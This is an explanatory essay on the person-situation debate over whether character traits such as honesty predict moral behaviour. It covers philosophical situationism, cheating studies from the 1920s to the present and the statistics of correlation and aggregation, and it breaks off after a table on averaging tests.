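# Situationism and character in the prediction of moral behaviour

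## Traits, situations and what it means to be consistent

Situationism is the view in psychology that situations explain people's conduct better than broad traits such as honesty or shyness do. By contrast, people ordinarily explain conduct by traits, saying that a woman returned a wallet because she is honest or that a man left a party early because he is shy. Researchers who tested schoolchildren's honesty in the 1920s already doubted such explanations, but the dispute took hold among psychologists in 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. The psychologist David Funder recounts in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* that Mischel thought behaviour too inconsistent for broad traits to capture how individuals differ. From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that this evidence undermines ethical theories built on virtues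 such as courage and compassion. Their argument is called philosophical situationism.

Much of the dispute depends on what "consistent" means. Suppose a pupil copies in tests whenever the teacher leaves the room but has never stolen anything. An observer who knows about the copying can reasonably expect more of it at the next test. It is much less clear whether to expect her to take money from a coat in the cloakroom, though both acts are dishonest. Her clean record on theft is even harder to use, because it is some evidence about her only if she has had chances to steal, such as walking past unattended purses.

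### Stability and consistency

A trait is a lasting disposition to think, feel and act in a certain way. Like other dispositions, it can be present without showing. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a generous person is generous even while asleep. This makes it easy to attribute traits to people on little evidence, so Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, proposes a rule of evidence. Someone who has a trait will show the matching behaviour, in situations that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. A person can therefore lapse once and still have the trait, but showing the behaviour only slightly more often than chance is not enough. Doris does not quantify "markedly" because the standard plausibly varies by trait. People expect a loyal friend never to fail them, but may call someone compassionate who helps on only some of the occasions when she could.

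The rule also applies to a man whose friends say he is friendly but too shy to show it. Doris accepts that this is possible, but says that if shyness always stops the man from acting friendly, whoever calls him friendly bears the burden of proof.

Philosophers use "character trait" to mean a trait for which a person can deserve moral praise or blame, such as honesty or cruelty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives a settled preference for coffee over tea as an example of a trait that doesn't qualify. Doris adds that character traits involve a person's values in a way that other traits need not. An honest woman presumably values honesty, whereas an introvert may wish that she enjoyed parties.

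Doris separates two conditions that the traditional picture of character combines:

- **Stability** is acting alike when the same kind of situation recurs. The pupil who copies at every unsupervised test is stable in this respect.
- **Cross-situational consistency** is acting alike across different kinds of situation that call for the same trait, including situations that make it hard to show. For the pupil to be consistently dishonest, she would also have to steal, or lie to her friends, or cheat at cards.

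A trait that meets both conditions is a global trait. *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of temperance. A temperate woman eats moderately every time she visits a restaurant, but also at home, at airports and alone, and she shows the same restraint with drink and sex. A local trait, such as honesty in school tests, is confined to a narrow kind of situation. Doris thinks the evidence counts against widespread global traits but not against local ones. He expects the local ones to be very narrow, so that somebody might reliably help in one setting and reliably fail to help in another that looks almost the same.

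Everyday talk about character includes traits that are narrower than unqualified honesty or courage but much wider than Doris's. Kupperman, in *Indispensability of Character*, points out that people have long described a man as honest about money but less so about sex, or as brave in physical danger but timid about rejection. How wide a trait is depends on where one kind of situation stops and the next begins, and the theory is weak on this point. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character*, a review of Doris's book, objects that he gives no satisfactory account of what counts as a situation. Both conditions, stability and consistency, depend on such an account. A pupil who copies in both a spelling test and an arithmetic test is merely stable if the tests are the same kind of situation, but has begun to be consistent if they are different kinds.

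Observers can easily mistake stability for consistency, because they mostly see one another in only a few settings. A pupil's teacher sees her in class and her parents see her at home, and each may form a confident and quite different view of her character. Some of the regularity that people notice in each other may therefore come from the regularity of their circumstances, which is the explanation Doris prefers.

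Stability over time and consistency across situations may go together in practice, though the first does not entail the second. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, collected reports from 42 people at 3,512 randomly chosen moments. Single responses were seldom highly consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be both stable and consistent. The more stable responses were also more consistent. The study relied on self-reports and mainly concerned feelings, so it is at best indirect evidence about whether a pupil who copies will also steal.

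### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Writers on both sides of the debate have confused three questions: whether people differ from one another in lasting ways, whether those differences predict what someone will do on a particular occasion, and whether most people are virtuous. An answer to one leaves the others largely open.

Hardly anyone disputes that people differ in lasting ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) rejects the charge, often made by critics, that Harman and Doris deny the existence of traits. Such a denial would amount to denying individual differences in disposition, which neither camp does. Doris has repeatedly affirmed that traits exist, and Harman, whose early remarks were more sweeping, wrote in 2009 that social psychology does not show otherwise. Both camps now treat conduct as a product of both person and situation. They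 disagree about how to describe the differences between people and what ethics should make of them.

Psychologists fought hardest over prediction. A lasting difference between people may be real and still be a poor guide to what someone will do on a particular occasion. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that both sides are right, because traits predict behaviour at a given moment only weakly but predict a person's typical conduct over long stretches very well. An employer choosing a cashier wants to use knowledge of character to predict typical conduct, while a detective wants to use it to work out who emptied the till last night.

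The question about virtue belongs to ethics as much as to psychology. Virtue ethics is the approach to morality that centres on virtues, meaning excellent and deeply rooted traits of character, while rival theories centre on duties or consequences. On this account, lasting character matters because an honest person reliably notices, values and acts on the right reasons, and a good deed done from fear of being caught does not make anyone honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) therefore calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one act, or even a series of similar acts, so the pupil's clean record on theft, however long, would not be enough to show that the pupil is honest.

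Harman and Doris concluded that most people lack both the traditional virtues and the traditional vices, such as consistent cruelty or dishonesty. They did not claim that compassion is impossible, and Doris allows that the experiments are compatible with a few people being truly virtuous. Even if all of this is right, people could still differ sharply and permanently from one another.

### Rank order and level

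The table illustrates the separation with invented figures. Ana, Ben and Cleo each take twenty tests in each of three settings, and the table shows how many tests each of them cheats on.

| | Marks own test at home | Teacher leaves the room | Teacher stands at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Cleo | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Each pupil cheats six more times on the test with the teacher out of the room than on the home test. Yet Ana remains the most honest of the three and Cleo the least, with the same gaps between them. This is rank-order consistency, which means that individuals keep their places relative to one another across situations, even if the average level of conduct changes. It is perfect here, even though the setting has a large enough effect that Ana cheats more often with the teacher out of the room than Ben does at home.

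Nobody cheats when the teacher is at the desk, so the setting alone is enough to predict every test correctly, and knowing the pupils' histories would not improve the prediction. Cleo's twenty tests without cheating are not evidence of honesty, since any pupil would have done the same. Doris argues more generally that conduct is evidence of a trait only when at least some of the situations are unfavourable enough that people's behaviour in them varies.

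If the zeros were moved to the home test, where cheating is easy, the three pupils would still be indistinguishable and a measure of differences between them would still predict nothing, but the reason might now be that all three are honest. A virtue need not be unusual. Badhwar (2013) observes in *Moral Character* that people's characters nearly always set them apart from one another, but that being distinctive is not essential to having a character. So the absence of differences cannot show that virtue is absent. Nor is a perfectly preserved ranking evidence enough of virtue, since Ana comes top in both of the settings where the pupils differ but cheats half the time in one of them.

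Psychologists who defend traits usually mean by consistency that people keep roughly the same ranking across situations. In Funder's example, almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but the most talkative guest will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue. Funder thinks a personality trait involves this relative consistency, and that it is a misunderstanding to equate it with "acting the same way all the time". Doris does not require identical behaviour either, but he does require a person to do reliably what the trait demands. Ana therefore differs from other pupils in honesty by Funder's standard, but is not reliable enough to count as honest by Doris's. Much of the disagreement between trait psychologists and philosophical situationists comes from this difference in standards, because the same pupils can keep their ranking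 without behaving reliably.

### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence about traits comes as a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It measures how closely two sets of scores go together, and runs from −1 through 0 to +1. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the group's average on one measure and divide by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the group is spread. Do the same for the second measure. Then multiply each person's two results together and average the products:

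*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*ₓ*z*ᵧ

Here *n* is the number of people, and *z*ₓ and *z*ᵧ are one person's two standardised distances. A person raises *r* by scoring above average on both measures or below average on both, and lowers it by scoring above average on one and below on the other.

The first two columns of the table correlate perfectly (*r* = 1). In both, Ana is four below the average, Ben is at the average and Cleo is four above. The six extra acts of cheating do not affect *r*, because the calculation subtracts each setting's average first. A correlation across people therefore does not reflect any change that affects everybody equally. No *r* can be calculated for the third column, because the pupils do not differ and the spread is zero.

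Situationists argued that the correlation between a trait score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceeds .30, or at most .40. How large that seems depends partly on how it is expressed. Squaring .30 gives .09, and researchers then say that the trait "explains" 9 per cent of the variance, which sounds very small. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* lists this squaring among the common practices that mislead readers about the size of an effect, and recommends comparison with familiar cases or concrete consequences instead. Funder cites the well-known tendency for higher places to be colder, where the correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature is −.34.

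*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) introduced a simple way to convert a correlation, *r*, into concrete consequences. Suppose an honesty questionnaire divides 200 pupils into a more honest half and a less honest half, and 100 of the 200 go on to cheat. If the questionnaire were useless, 50 pupils in each half would cheat. The conversion adds half of *r*, expressed in percentage points, to the less honest half's 50 per cent cheating rate and subtracts the same amount from the other half's. With *r* = .30, about 65 per cent of the less honest half cheat, against 35 per cent of the more honest half. Predictions based on the questionnaire would then be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. With *r* = .40, they would be right 70 per cent of the time. That accuracy is useful to an employer with many posts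 to fill, but it is a poor basis for accusing any one pupil.

The percentages hold only when both splits are even. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) warn that the display "dramatically distorts" effects when the overall rate is far from one half, and serious misconduct is usually rare. Suppose only 20 of the 200 pupils cheat and *r* is still .30. Then 19 of the cheats are in the less honest half and one is in the other. Predicting who cheats from the questionnaire is correct for 118 of the 200 pupils, while predicting that nobody cheats is correct for 180. A teacher who suspected everyone in the less honest half would catch 19 of the 20 cheats but wrongly suspect 81 other pupils.

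## How consistent honesty is across settings

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, which is still the largest attempt to find out whether a pupil who copies will also steal. Columbia University's Teachers College ran it jointly with the Institute of Social and Religious Research. Their staff gave some 11,000 schoolchildren, mostly aged between eight and sixteen, a selection from about 33 tests of conduct. Many tested honesty, while others tested self-control or "service", Hartshorne and May's term for generosity and cooperation. In one service test, children who had just received a pencil case full of supplies could give some of them to children who had none. In a self-control test, they could keep working at a difficult puzzle or give up.

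Hartshorne and May did not want to infer character from what children say about right and wrong. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), they describe a separate set of written tests of moral knowledge and treat the connection between that knowledge and conduct as something to discover. In one item, they asked pupils whether it was true that a youngster who can cheat without getting caught "shows more good sense" than one who doesn't cheat. In another, they asked pupils whether they had a duty to tell the teacher about a mark higher than they deserved.

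These tests were hard to score because there is no agreed set of correct answers to ethical questions. For the true-or-false items, Hartshorne and May used the answers on which at least 75 per cent of a class of sixty graduate students agreed. Where agreement was weaker, they usually followed the majority, but they overruled it when they thought it reflected convention or ignorance, as when 55 per cent of the class believed that success always comes from hard work. A test of conduct avoids much of this difficulty because it records whether a pupil changed her answers.

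### How the Inquiry caught cheats

A test of honesty has to let the child cheat apparently unseen, yet give the tester evidence of any cheating. Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues (1928) describe their methods for this in *Studies in Deceit*, the first volume of the Inquiry's results.

The simplest way to detect cheating was to copy the pupils' papers. Pupils sat an ordinary classroom test, and the staff collected their answers and secretly recorded them. At a later session, the pupils marked their own papers with an answer key. The staff then compared the papers with the record to find any changed answers.

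To detect cheating at home, the staff had each pupil take one version of a test at home, with instructions not to use any help, and another version under supervision. If her score at home was far higher, she had probably used a dictionary or asked someone. This evidence is less certain than a changed answer because scores vary a little anyway, so the staff had to decide how large a gap counted as cheating.

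Other tests used tasks that are nearly impossible to do well without cheating. In one, children had to shut their eyes and put a pencil mark inside each of several small circles scattered over a page. A very good score meant that the child had peeked.

The staff adapted the same ideas to sport and play outside lessons. In the athletic tests, which included chin-ups, a standing jump and a test of grip strength, an examiner noted each child's best practice attempts, then left the child to record further attempts alone. Tired children seldom beat their best by much, so a large improvement was suspicious. At parties, the children played blindfold games in which they could peep. To test for theft, the staff handed out boxes that each held puzzles and a coin, let the pupils return the boxes themselves, and checked which coins were missing. They also used a questionnaire to ask pupils whether they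 had cheated on the earlier tests, and they already knew the answer for many of them.

### What the 1920s results showed

Pupils who cheated on one kind of test were only slightly more likely than others to cheat on a different kind. The average correlation usually quoted from Hartshorne and colleagues is about .23, although some later writers averaged a different selection of tests and put it nearer .30. If half the pupils cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of .23 means that about 62 per cent of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 38 per cent of those who do not cheat on the first. A teacher who discovered that a girl had peeped in a party game would therefore learn only a little about whether she cheats on her homework.

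Pupils were much more consistent when the same kind of test was repeated. Copying from an answer key in a general-knowledge test correlated at about .79 with copying from a key in a parallel test some six months later. If we again assume that half the pupils copied on each test, about 90 per cent of those who copied the first time would copy the second time, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The pupils were therefore quite stable in Doris's sense, at least on this test, even though they showed little consistency across different situations.

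Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular situations, rather than having a single trait of honesty that they carry from one setting to another. They thought that conduct carries over to a new situation only as far as it shares features with the earlier one. Few pupils cheated at every opportunity, and few never cheated. How often a pupil cheated did not predict which tests she would cheat on.

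How strongly the correlation of .23 supports this conclusion depends partly on how noisy each test was. A child may have a headache during a single test, or sit next to someone whose paper is tempting to copy, and noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is how well a test agrees with a repeat of itself. If every test had been as repeatable as the answer-key test, the correction would raise .23 only to .29 (.23 ÷ .79). If the typical reliability were .50, the corrected figure would be .46. Noise therefore cannot easily explain the whole gap, but it may explain a good part of it, and later researchers who averaged several tests for each child found considerably more consistency.

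The tests also differed in how much each pupil could gain by cheating. A strong boy has no need to lie about his chin-ups, and a girl who already knows the words has no need of a dictionary, so the fact that they didn't cheat on those tests is poor evidence of honesty. It is also unclear how the pupils understood what they were doing. Some may not have thought it dishonest to look up a word at home, an objection that virtue ethicists emphasise.

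### Cheating that nobody can trace

Modern researchers usually test honesty with tasks that require no skill, and often with ones where no individual can be caught lying. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin in private, and everyone who reports heads receives a bonus. About 500 should get heads. If 700 report heads, many of them must be lying, but the researchers can't tell which ones.

The researcher can still estimate how many people were dishonest. Assume that honest people report what they threw, and that dishonest people claim to have won regardless. Let *p* be the chance of really winning, *q* the share of people who claim a win, and *d* the share who are dishonest. The claims then come from all the dishonest people and from the honest people who were lucky:

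*q* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

Rearranging this gives:

*d* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = .5 and *q* = .7, *d* is .4, so about 400 of the 1,000 people would have claimed the bonus whatever they threw. Roughly 200 of them threw heads and didn't have to lie.

The assumption about how dishonest people behave is a simplification. Experimenters who managed to observe individuals in such lotteries found that some cheats never toss the coin, some toss it and lie about the result, and others keep tossing until they like the result. Someone who allows herself one extra toss after tails will report heads three-quarters of the time, so the formula in effect counts her as half a dishonest person.

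To measure consistency, a researcher needs to give the same people at least two such tasks and look at how their claims combine. The table uses the invented figures again, with 40 per cent of people dishonest on each of two coin tosses. In the first row, the same people are dishonest both times. In the second, dishonesty on one toss is unrelated to dishonesty on the other.

| | Claim two wins | Claim one win | Claim no wins |
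|---|---|---|---|
| Same 400 people dishonest both times | 550 | 300 | 150 |
| Dishonesty on the two tosses unrelated | 490 | 420 | 90 |

In both rows, 700 people claim a win on each toss, so the rows differ only in the combinations of claims. If the actual figure for two wins were 520, halfway between the rows, about 280 people would have been dishonest on both tosses. Then 70 per cent of those who were dishonest on the first toss would also have been dishonest on the second, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

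The ordinary correlation between people's reports would badly understate their consistency here. In the first row, everyone is either honest both times or dishonest both times, yet the correlation is only .29 because honest people's luck changes from one toss to the next. Situationists take a correlation of about that size as a sign of how little traits predict. With a one-in-ten chance of really winning, the same perfect consistency would give a correlation of .78. Researchers using such tasks therefore need a statistical model that separates luck from dishonesty before they can say how consistent people are.

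Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, developed a new model for estimating how consistent dishonesty is and applied it to a demographically varied sample of 1,916 people. They measured each person's dishonesty three times, up to three years apart. The tasks changed between occasions, and so did what people could gain by lying, which was sometimes money and sometimes escape from tedious work. They report estimates for 796 people who did a coin toss, a lottery and a "mind game". In a typical mind game, the participant privately thinks of a number, sees a random one, and reports whether the two match, so only the participant knows whether the report is true.

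On all three occasions, more people claimed a win than would be expected if everyone reported honestly, and in most cases dishonesty was strongly consistent across tasks, according to the model. People's answers to personality questionnaires were also related to dishonesty and to how consistent it was. The questionnaires measured Honesty-Humility, on which low scorers tend to be unfair, corruptible and stingy, and the Dark Factor, a general tendency to put one's own gain above the harm it does to others. Because the questionnaires do not involve tossing coins, these links make it harder to dismiss the consistency as a habit that people picked up from the tasks.

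Thielmann, quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, says that earlier researchers compared very different situations, and that using similar ones gives a less distorted estimate of consistency. Whether it is less distorted depends on what one wants to estimate. Holding the structure of the situation fixed, as her team did, is the right way to test whether people have a lasting willingness to lie for profit when they cannot be caught. But testing whether honesty is a global trait requires situations that differ a great deal, and leaving them out would distort the answer. Thielmann herself warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another.

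The researchers can estimate that most dishonest people were dishonest again, but they cannot identify those people to an employer, because anyone who claims a win on a coin toss may have won.

### Pupils who cheated once

Results from Hungarian schools suggest the opposite. In *Who Cheats?*, Keller and Kiss (2024) tested pupils aged about ten to sixteen twice, roughly seven months apart, using computer versions of a dice task. Unlike a private coin toss, the task recorded each pupil's rolls, so Keller and Kiss could tell which individuals had lied. They kept the data anonymous and told neither teachers nor parents.

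On the first occasion, in May 2020, 1,142 pupils took part from home because the pandemic had closed their classrooms. They ranked six small prizes, such as a mug, a pen and a badge, from most to least wanted. They then rolled a virtual die and typed in the number, knowing that a 1 would earn their first choice and a 6 their last. About 13 per cent misreported the roll. Keller and Kiss changed the task for the second occasion, mostly in December of the same year, in case pupils remembered it. This time 1,287 pupils took part at school. Reporting a 6 earned a mug and any other number earned a bookmark, but the five-sided virtual die had no 6. About 33 per cent of the pupils lied by reporting one.

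Among the 567 pupils who took part both times, 61 per cent never cheated, 35 per cent cheated once and 4 per cent, or 25 pupils, cheated twice. If these pupils cheated at the same rates as the full samples, about 23 would have cheated twice by chance. Keller and Kiss found no significant association between cheating on the two occasions. Pupils who had cheated the first time were about six percentage points more likely than the others to cheat the second time, a correlation of only about .04.

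By the same rough calculation, about 70 of the 567 pupils cheated on the first task, and only about 25 of them cheated again on the second, when everybody had a reason to. That is a little over a third, hardly more than the rate for pupils in general. The first task may have missed some dishonest pupils, because anyone who rolled a 1 already had her favourite prize and no reason to lie, but this cannot explain why most of the known cheats stopped. The estimate is imprecise because so few pupils cheated the first time, so the study could have missed a modest association, though it is very unlikely to have missed one as strong as the consistency that Thielmann and colleagues report.

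Keller and Kiss conclude that adolescents' dishonesty is more spontaneous than people have assumed, and probably depends on the situation. They also tested whether cheating was related to eight characteristics, including age, sex, school marks, patience and disruptive behaviour in class, and found no consistent pattern. This second result is less relevant to whether traits exist, because a lasting disposition to cheat might be unrelated to a pupil's marks or the number of books in her home, and Keller and Kiss did not include a personality measure of honesty.

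In Keller and Kiss's data, a pupil's classroom accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in cheating when pupils did the task at home and 23 per cent when they did it at school. They suggest that group norms may explain the difference. Pupils sitting together might have seen what their neighbours were reporting, or picked up a shared sense of whether cheating mattered. Either would make a pupil's own past behaviour less useful for predicting what she did.

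A much smaller experiment in Germany varied the tasks more widely. Sixty-three university students, most studying sport, earned small payments for spotting differences between pairs of pictures, throwing balls into a bucket and hanging from a bar with their chins above it. Half of the picture pairs were identical, so a student who claimed to see a difference in an identical pair was either lying or mistaken. The students believed they were alone during the physical tasks, but a hidden camera recorded how well they actually did.

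Between 49 and 59 per cent of the students over-reported on each task. Eight were honest on all three tasks, 28 over-reported on one, 17 on two and ten on all three. If honesty on one task had been unrelated to honesty on the others, about six students would have been honest on all three and about ten would have over-reported on all three, so the pattern is close to chance. This comparison is rough because the published counts are inconsistent. The figures for each task add up to 103 cases of over-reporting, but the figures for students add up to only 92. Some of the over-reporting was probably innocent, since a student who overstated her time by one second counted as dishonest.

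The researchers nevertheless concluded that the *amount* of dishonesty was stable across tasks, because students' over-reporting did not vary from task to task by significantly more than a low threshold. This evidence is weak. A test on 63 people can easily miss real variation, and the average variation they observed was more than twice the threshold. Their own statistical model is more useful, and attributes about 24 per cent of the variation in the amount of over-reporting to differences between students. That implies a correlation of roughly .2 between any two tasks, which is consistent with the low correlations Hartshorne and May found.

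### Truthfulness from day to day

Most everyday dishonesty consists of talk rather than cheating in games with dice and coins. In six studies with a total of 2,797 participants, psychologists developed questionnaires to measure truthfulness, which they defined as a tendency to express one's beliefs accurately and without misleading others. They asked participants about their truthfulness both in general and in particular conversations. The questions covered what people believed and wanted as well as what they said, so that someone who told the truth reluctantly would score lower than someone who told it gladly.

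In one of these studies, 199 people recalled up to ten situations, which the researchers had chosen to vary the pressures on people to be truthful or untruthful. People said they had been less truthful when trying to escape a conversation, a chore or blame, and more truthful when delivering bad news or explaining instructions. About 90 per cent of the variation in their answers was between situations and about 10 per cent was between people. People's goals accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation. Their scores for general truthfulness correlated at .25 with their truthfulness in a single situation, and about twice as highly with their average across all the situations.

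Another of the studies followed 181 people through three weeks of ordinary life and collected 5,376 reports. Slightly more than half of the variation in honesty was between people, and the rest was within people, from one conversation to the next. In a separate group of 632 people who counted their lies for 91 days, stable differences between individuals explained about 58 per cent of the variation in how often people lied, and day-to-day changes explained the rest. Roughly three-quarters of this group consistently lied infrequently, while a few prolific liars told most of the lies.

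The share of variation in honesty that belongs to persons depends on which situations the researchers include, so 10 per cent in one study and more than half in others are not conflicting estimates of how much character matters. When researchers pick ten situations for their differing pressures on the truth, the situations differ a lot and persons account for a small share of the variation. In an ordinary fortnight most conversations put little pressure on the truth, so situations add less variation. People may also arrange their lives so that they seldom face temptation, which makes them look more consistent than they would in a laboratory.

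All of these figures rest on people's reports of their own honesty, and people who often lie may not admit it in a questionnaire. In one of the six studies, people described themselves as completely honest in 81 per cent of episodes. Some of the stable differences may therefore reflect how people like to describe themselves, which would also make a person's general score agree more closely with her reports about particular days.

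### How far apart the situations are

Much of the disagreement between the 1920s results and those of Thielmann's team arises because the situations compared in the 1920s were less alike. In both a coin-toss task and a mind game, a participant knows something that nobody else can check, gains by misreporting it and runs no risk, and no particular person loses. This is true even if she does the two tasks years apart for different rewards. The acts compared in the 1920s, such as copying an answer, stealing a coin and exaggerating a chin-up count, differ more in who would mind, how likely the pupil is to get caught and whether she needs to cheat at all.

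Thielmann and colleagues call their situations "structurally comparable", and the consistency they found falls between stability and full cross-situational consistency. The task and the reward both changed, so it is more than stability in the narrow sense of the answer-key test, but it is much less than Doris requires of a global trait. People never had to choose between honesty and friendship, admit something embarrassing, or resist stealing from someone they knew. A person could be dishonest in all of these games and still return a lost wallet. Hartshorne and May could have accepted the result, because they expected conduct to carry over between situations with enough features in common.

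The distance between tasks does not explain everything, though. The two dice tasks in Hungary were by most standards closer to each other in structure than a coin toss is to a mind game, yet cheating on one barely predicted cheating on the other. The seven months between them cannot be responsible either, as that is well within the three years that Thielmann's team covered. The Hungarian pupils were much younger, and their willingness to cheat may not have settled. They also did one task alone at home and the other among classmates, which may have mattered more than the design of the dice. And a computer generated their rolls, so a suspicious pupil could have guessed that it was keeping a record, whereas nobody can record a number that an adult has only thought of. The two teams' studies differed in all these ways at once, so their results cannot show which difference made the pupils less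 consistent.

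## Predicting a single act and predicting an average

Walter Mischel used low correlations like Hartshorne and May's to challenge the whole study of personality. For *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he reviewed decades of attempts to predict people's behaviour from measures of their traits or from their behaviour in other situations. *Rotter and Mischel*, a Bay Path University textbook chapter, lists academic ability, achievement and cognitive style among the qualities that did carry over from one setting to another. But Mischel found little evidence of such consistency in moral behaviour, aggression, dependency, tolerance or attitudes.

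Theodore Newcomb had made an early attempt of this kind in 1929. He collected daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. If being outgoing is a broad trait, the boys who talk most at meals should also tend to seek company at play. But the average correlation between situations was only about .14. According to *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004), the result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the study of personality for social psychology.

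Mischel concluded that correlations between personality and behaviour seldom exceed about .30. In 1980 Richard Nisbett, another critic of broad traits, put the limit at .40. Both figures cover correlations between a trait score and an act as well as correlations between two acts in different situations. A correlation of a given size means something different in each case.

Suppose each act reflects a person's lasting level of honesty plus factors specific to the occasion, and lasting differences account for 23 per cent of the variance in single acts. Two acts by the same people will then correlate at .23, because they share only the lasting part. A perfect measure of honesty would correlate with a single act at √.23, or .48, and squaring that gives the correct 23 per cent. People who instead square Hartshorne and May's .23, a correlation between acts, to show how little honesty matters get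 5 per cent, which is too low.

Nisbett's limit of .40 is also about what we would expect if the pupils were like this. A questionnaire that measured only honesty, with a reliability of .70, would correlate with a single act at .48 × √.70 = .40.

### Situations on the same scale

Many readers assumed that if traits explain little, situations must explain the rest. On that view, a correlation of .30 leaves 91 per cent of the variance to the situation. David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested this assumption in 1983 by returning to famous experiments on the power of situations and converting their results into correlations. Funder lists these in his chapter for W. W. Norton:

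| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an incentive | Change of attitude | −.36 |
| How much of a hurry people were in | Helping | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| How isolated the victim was | Obedience | .42 |
| How close the authority figure was | Obedience | .36 |

A minus sign means that more of the first variable went with less of the second, so people in a hurry helped less. The last two rows come from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The situational effects in the table are some of the best known in psychology, and they are about as large as Nisbett's limit for traits and larger than most situational effects. Funder cites a wide-ranging review from 2003 in which the typical situational effect was .21, and about two-thirds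 of experiments fell between .06 and .36. If .40 is too small for traits to matter, then most of the situations that social psychologists have studied do not matter either.

The comparison refutes the idea that situations must be powerful because traits are weak, but it does not show that traits and situations are equally important. Milgram's .42 measures the difference between versions of his experiment in which the victim was more or less isolated. People were most surprised by how many participants obeyed at all, which the .42 does not measure because every version included an experimenter giving orders. To measure the effect of the orders, Funder and Ozer would have needed a comparison with people who received none.

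The two kinds of correlation also do not add up to a whole. Researchers usually calculate a trait's correlation among people in the same situation, which removes the situation's effect on the average. They calculate a situation's correlation by comparing groups in different conditions, treating differences between people within each group as noise. Squaring .40 gives 16 per cent and squaring .42 gives 18 per cent, but these are shares of different totals. Each total also includes variation from other traits, other features of the setting, individual reactions to particular settings and chance.

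The three invented pupils from earlier show how much the shares of variance depend on which settings the researcher chooses. Ana, Ben and Cleo cheated on 4, 8 and 12 tests at home, and each cheated on six more when the teacher left the room. Of the variance among those six scores, 54 per cent is between pupils and 46 per cent between settings. If the second setting had added only two acts of cheating per pupil, the pupils' share would have been 91 per cent, even though the pupils would have differed from one another just as much and the correlation between settings would still have been 1.

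Mischel wrote in 2004 that both sides had missed the point by arguing over whether the person or the situation accounted for more variance in behaviour. In his 1968 book, he had meant that researchers were looking for consistency in the wrong place, but most personality psychologists read it as an attempt to destroy their field.

### Whether .30 is small

Doris has since restated his case against broad traits in terms of effect sizes, arguing that "you can't squeeze robust traits out of r≤.3". As Romero (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, correlations between personality and behaviour across situations are typically .30 or lower, which by a common convention counts as small to medium, whereas a trait as dependable as a virtue should have a large effect.

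The convention comes from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called a correlation of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. He thought of a medium effect as one that a reasonably sensitive observer could see with the naked eye. Romero doubts that effects become noticeable at .30. People judging correlations from scatterplots in experiments notice little below .20 and badly underestimate anything between .20 and .60, and they presumably do worse in daily life. Cohen invited researchers to avoid his labels if they could.

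Romero prefers another of Doris's arguments, that traits influence behaviour less than people expect and situations influence it more. This at least gives a standard for calling an effect disconcertingly small, but using it requires knowing what people expected. For Milgram's experiment, researchers could ask people what percentage of participants would obey. Romero sees no comparable figures for how strongly people expect traits to predict behaviour, and without them nobody can say how large the gap is between the expected and actual influence of traits.

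A low correlation between two tests of honesty would not show a lack of virtue. If 95 out of 100 pupils are honest on each test, and lapses on one are unrelated to lapses on the other, the correlation is zero, yet about 90 pupils are honest both times.

### What averaging does

Defenders of traits also replied that Mischel had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Examiners test a pupil's arithmetic with many sums and add up the marks, because on any one sum she might misread a digit or happen to remember the answer. Aggregation likewise averages many of one person's acts so that chance and one-off influences cancel. Funder compares it to measuring a distance with metre sticks, which are sometimes placed too close together and sometimes too far apart.

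The gain is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the correlation between any two single tests, and set the variance of a single test's scores at 1. The lasting differences between pupils then contribute *r* and the influences peculiar to each test contribute 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* tests leaves the lasting part unchanged but divides the rest by *k*, provided that the one-off influences are unrelated. The lasting part's share of the variance in the averages is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to:

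*r*ₖ = *k**r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, named after the two psychologists who published it in 1910. It gives the expected correlation between an average of *k* tests and an average of *k* other tests of the same sort. For Hartshorne and May's .23 and ten tests, it gives 2.3 / 3.07, or about .75. With Newcomb's .14, an average over his 21 situations would correlate at about .77 with an average over 21 similar ones.

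The middle column of the next table shows how the correlation between two averages of *k* tests rises with *k* when single tests correlate at *r* = .23. The right-hand column shows the correlation between one such average and a single further test, which under the same assumptions is *r*√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

| Tests averaged | Correlation with an equally long average | Correlation with one further test |
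|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 5 | .60 | .37 |
| 10 | .75 | .42 |
| 30 | .90 | .45 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .48 |

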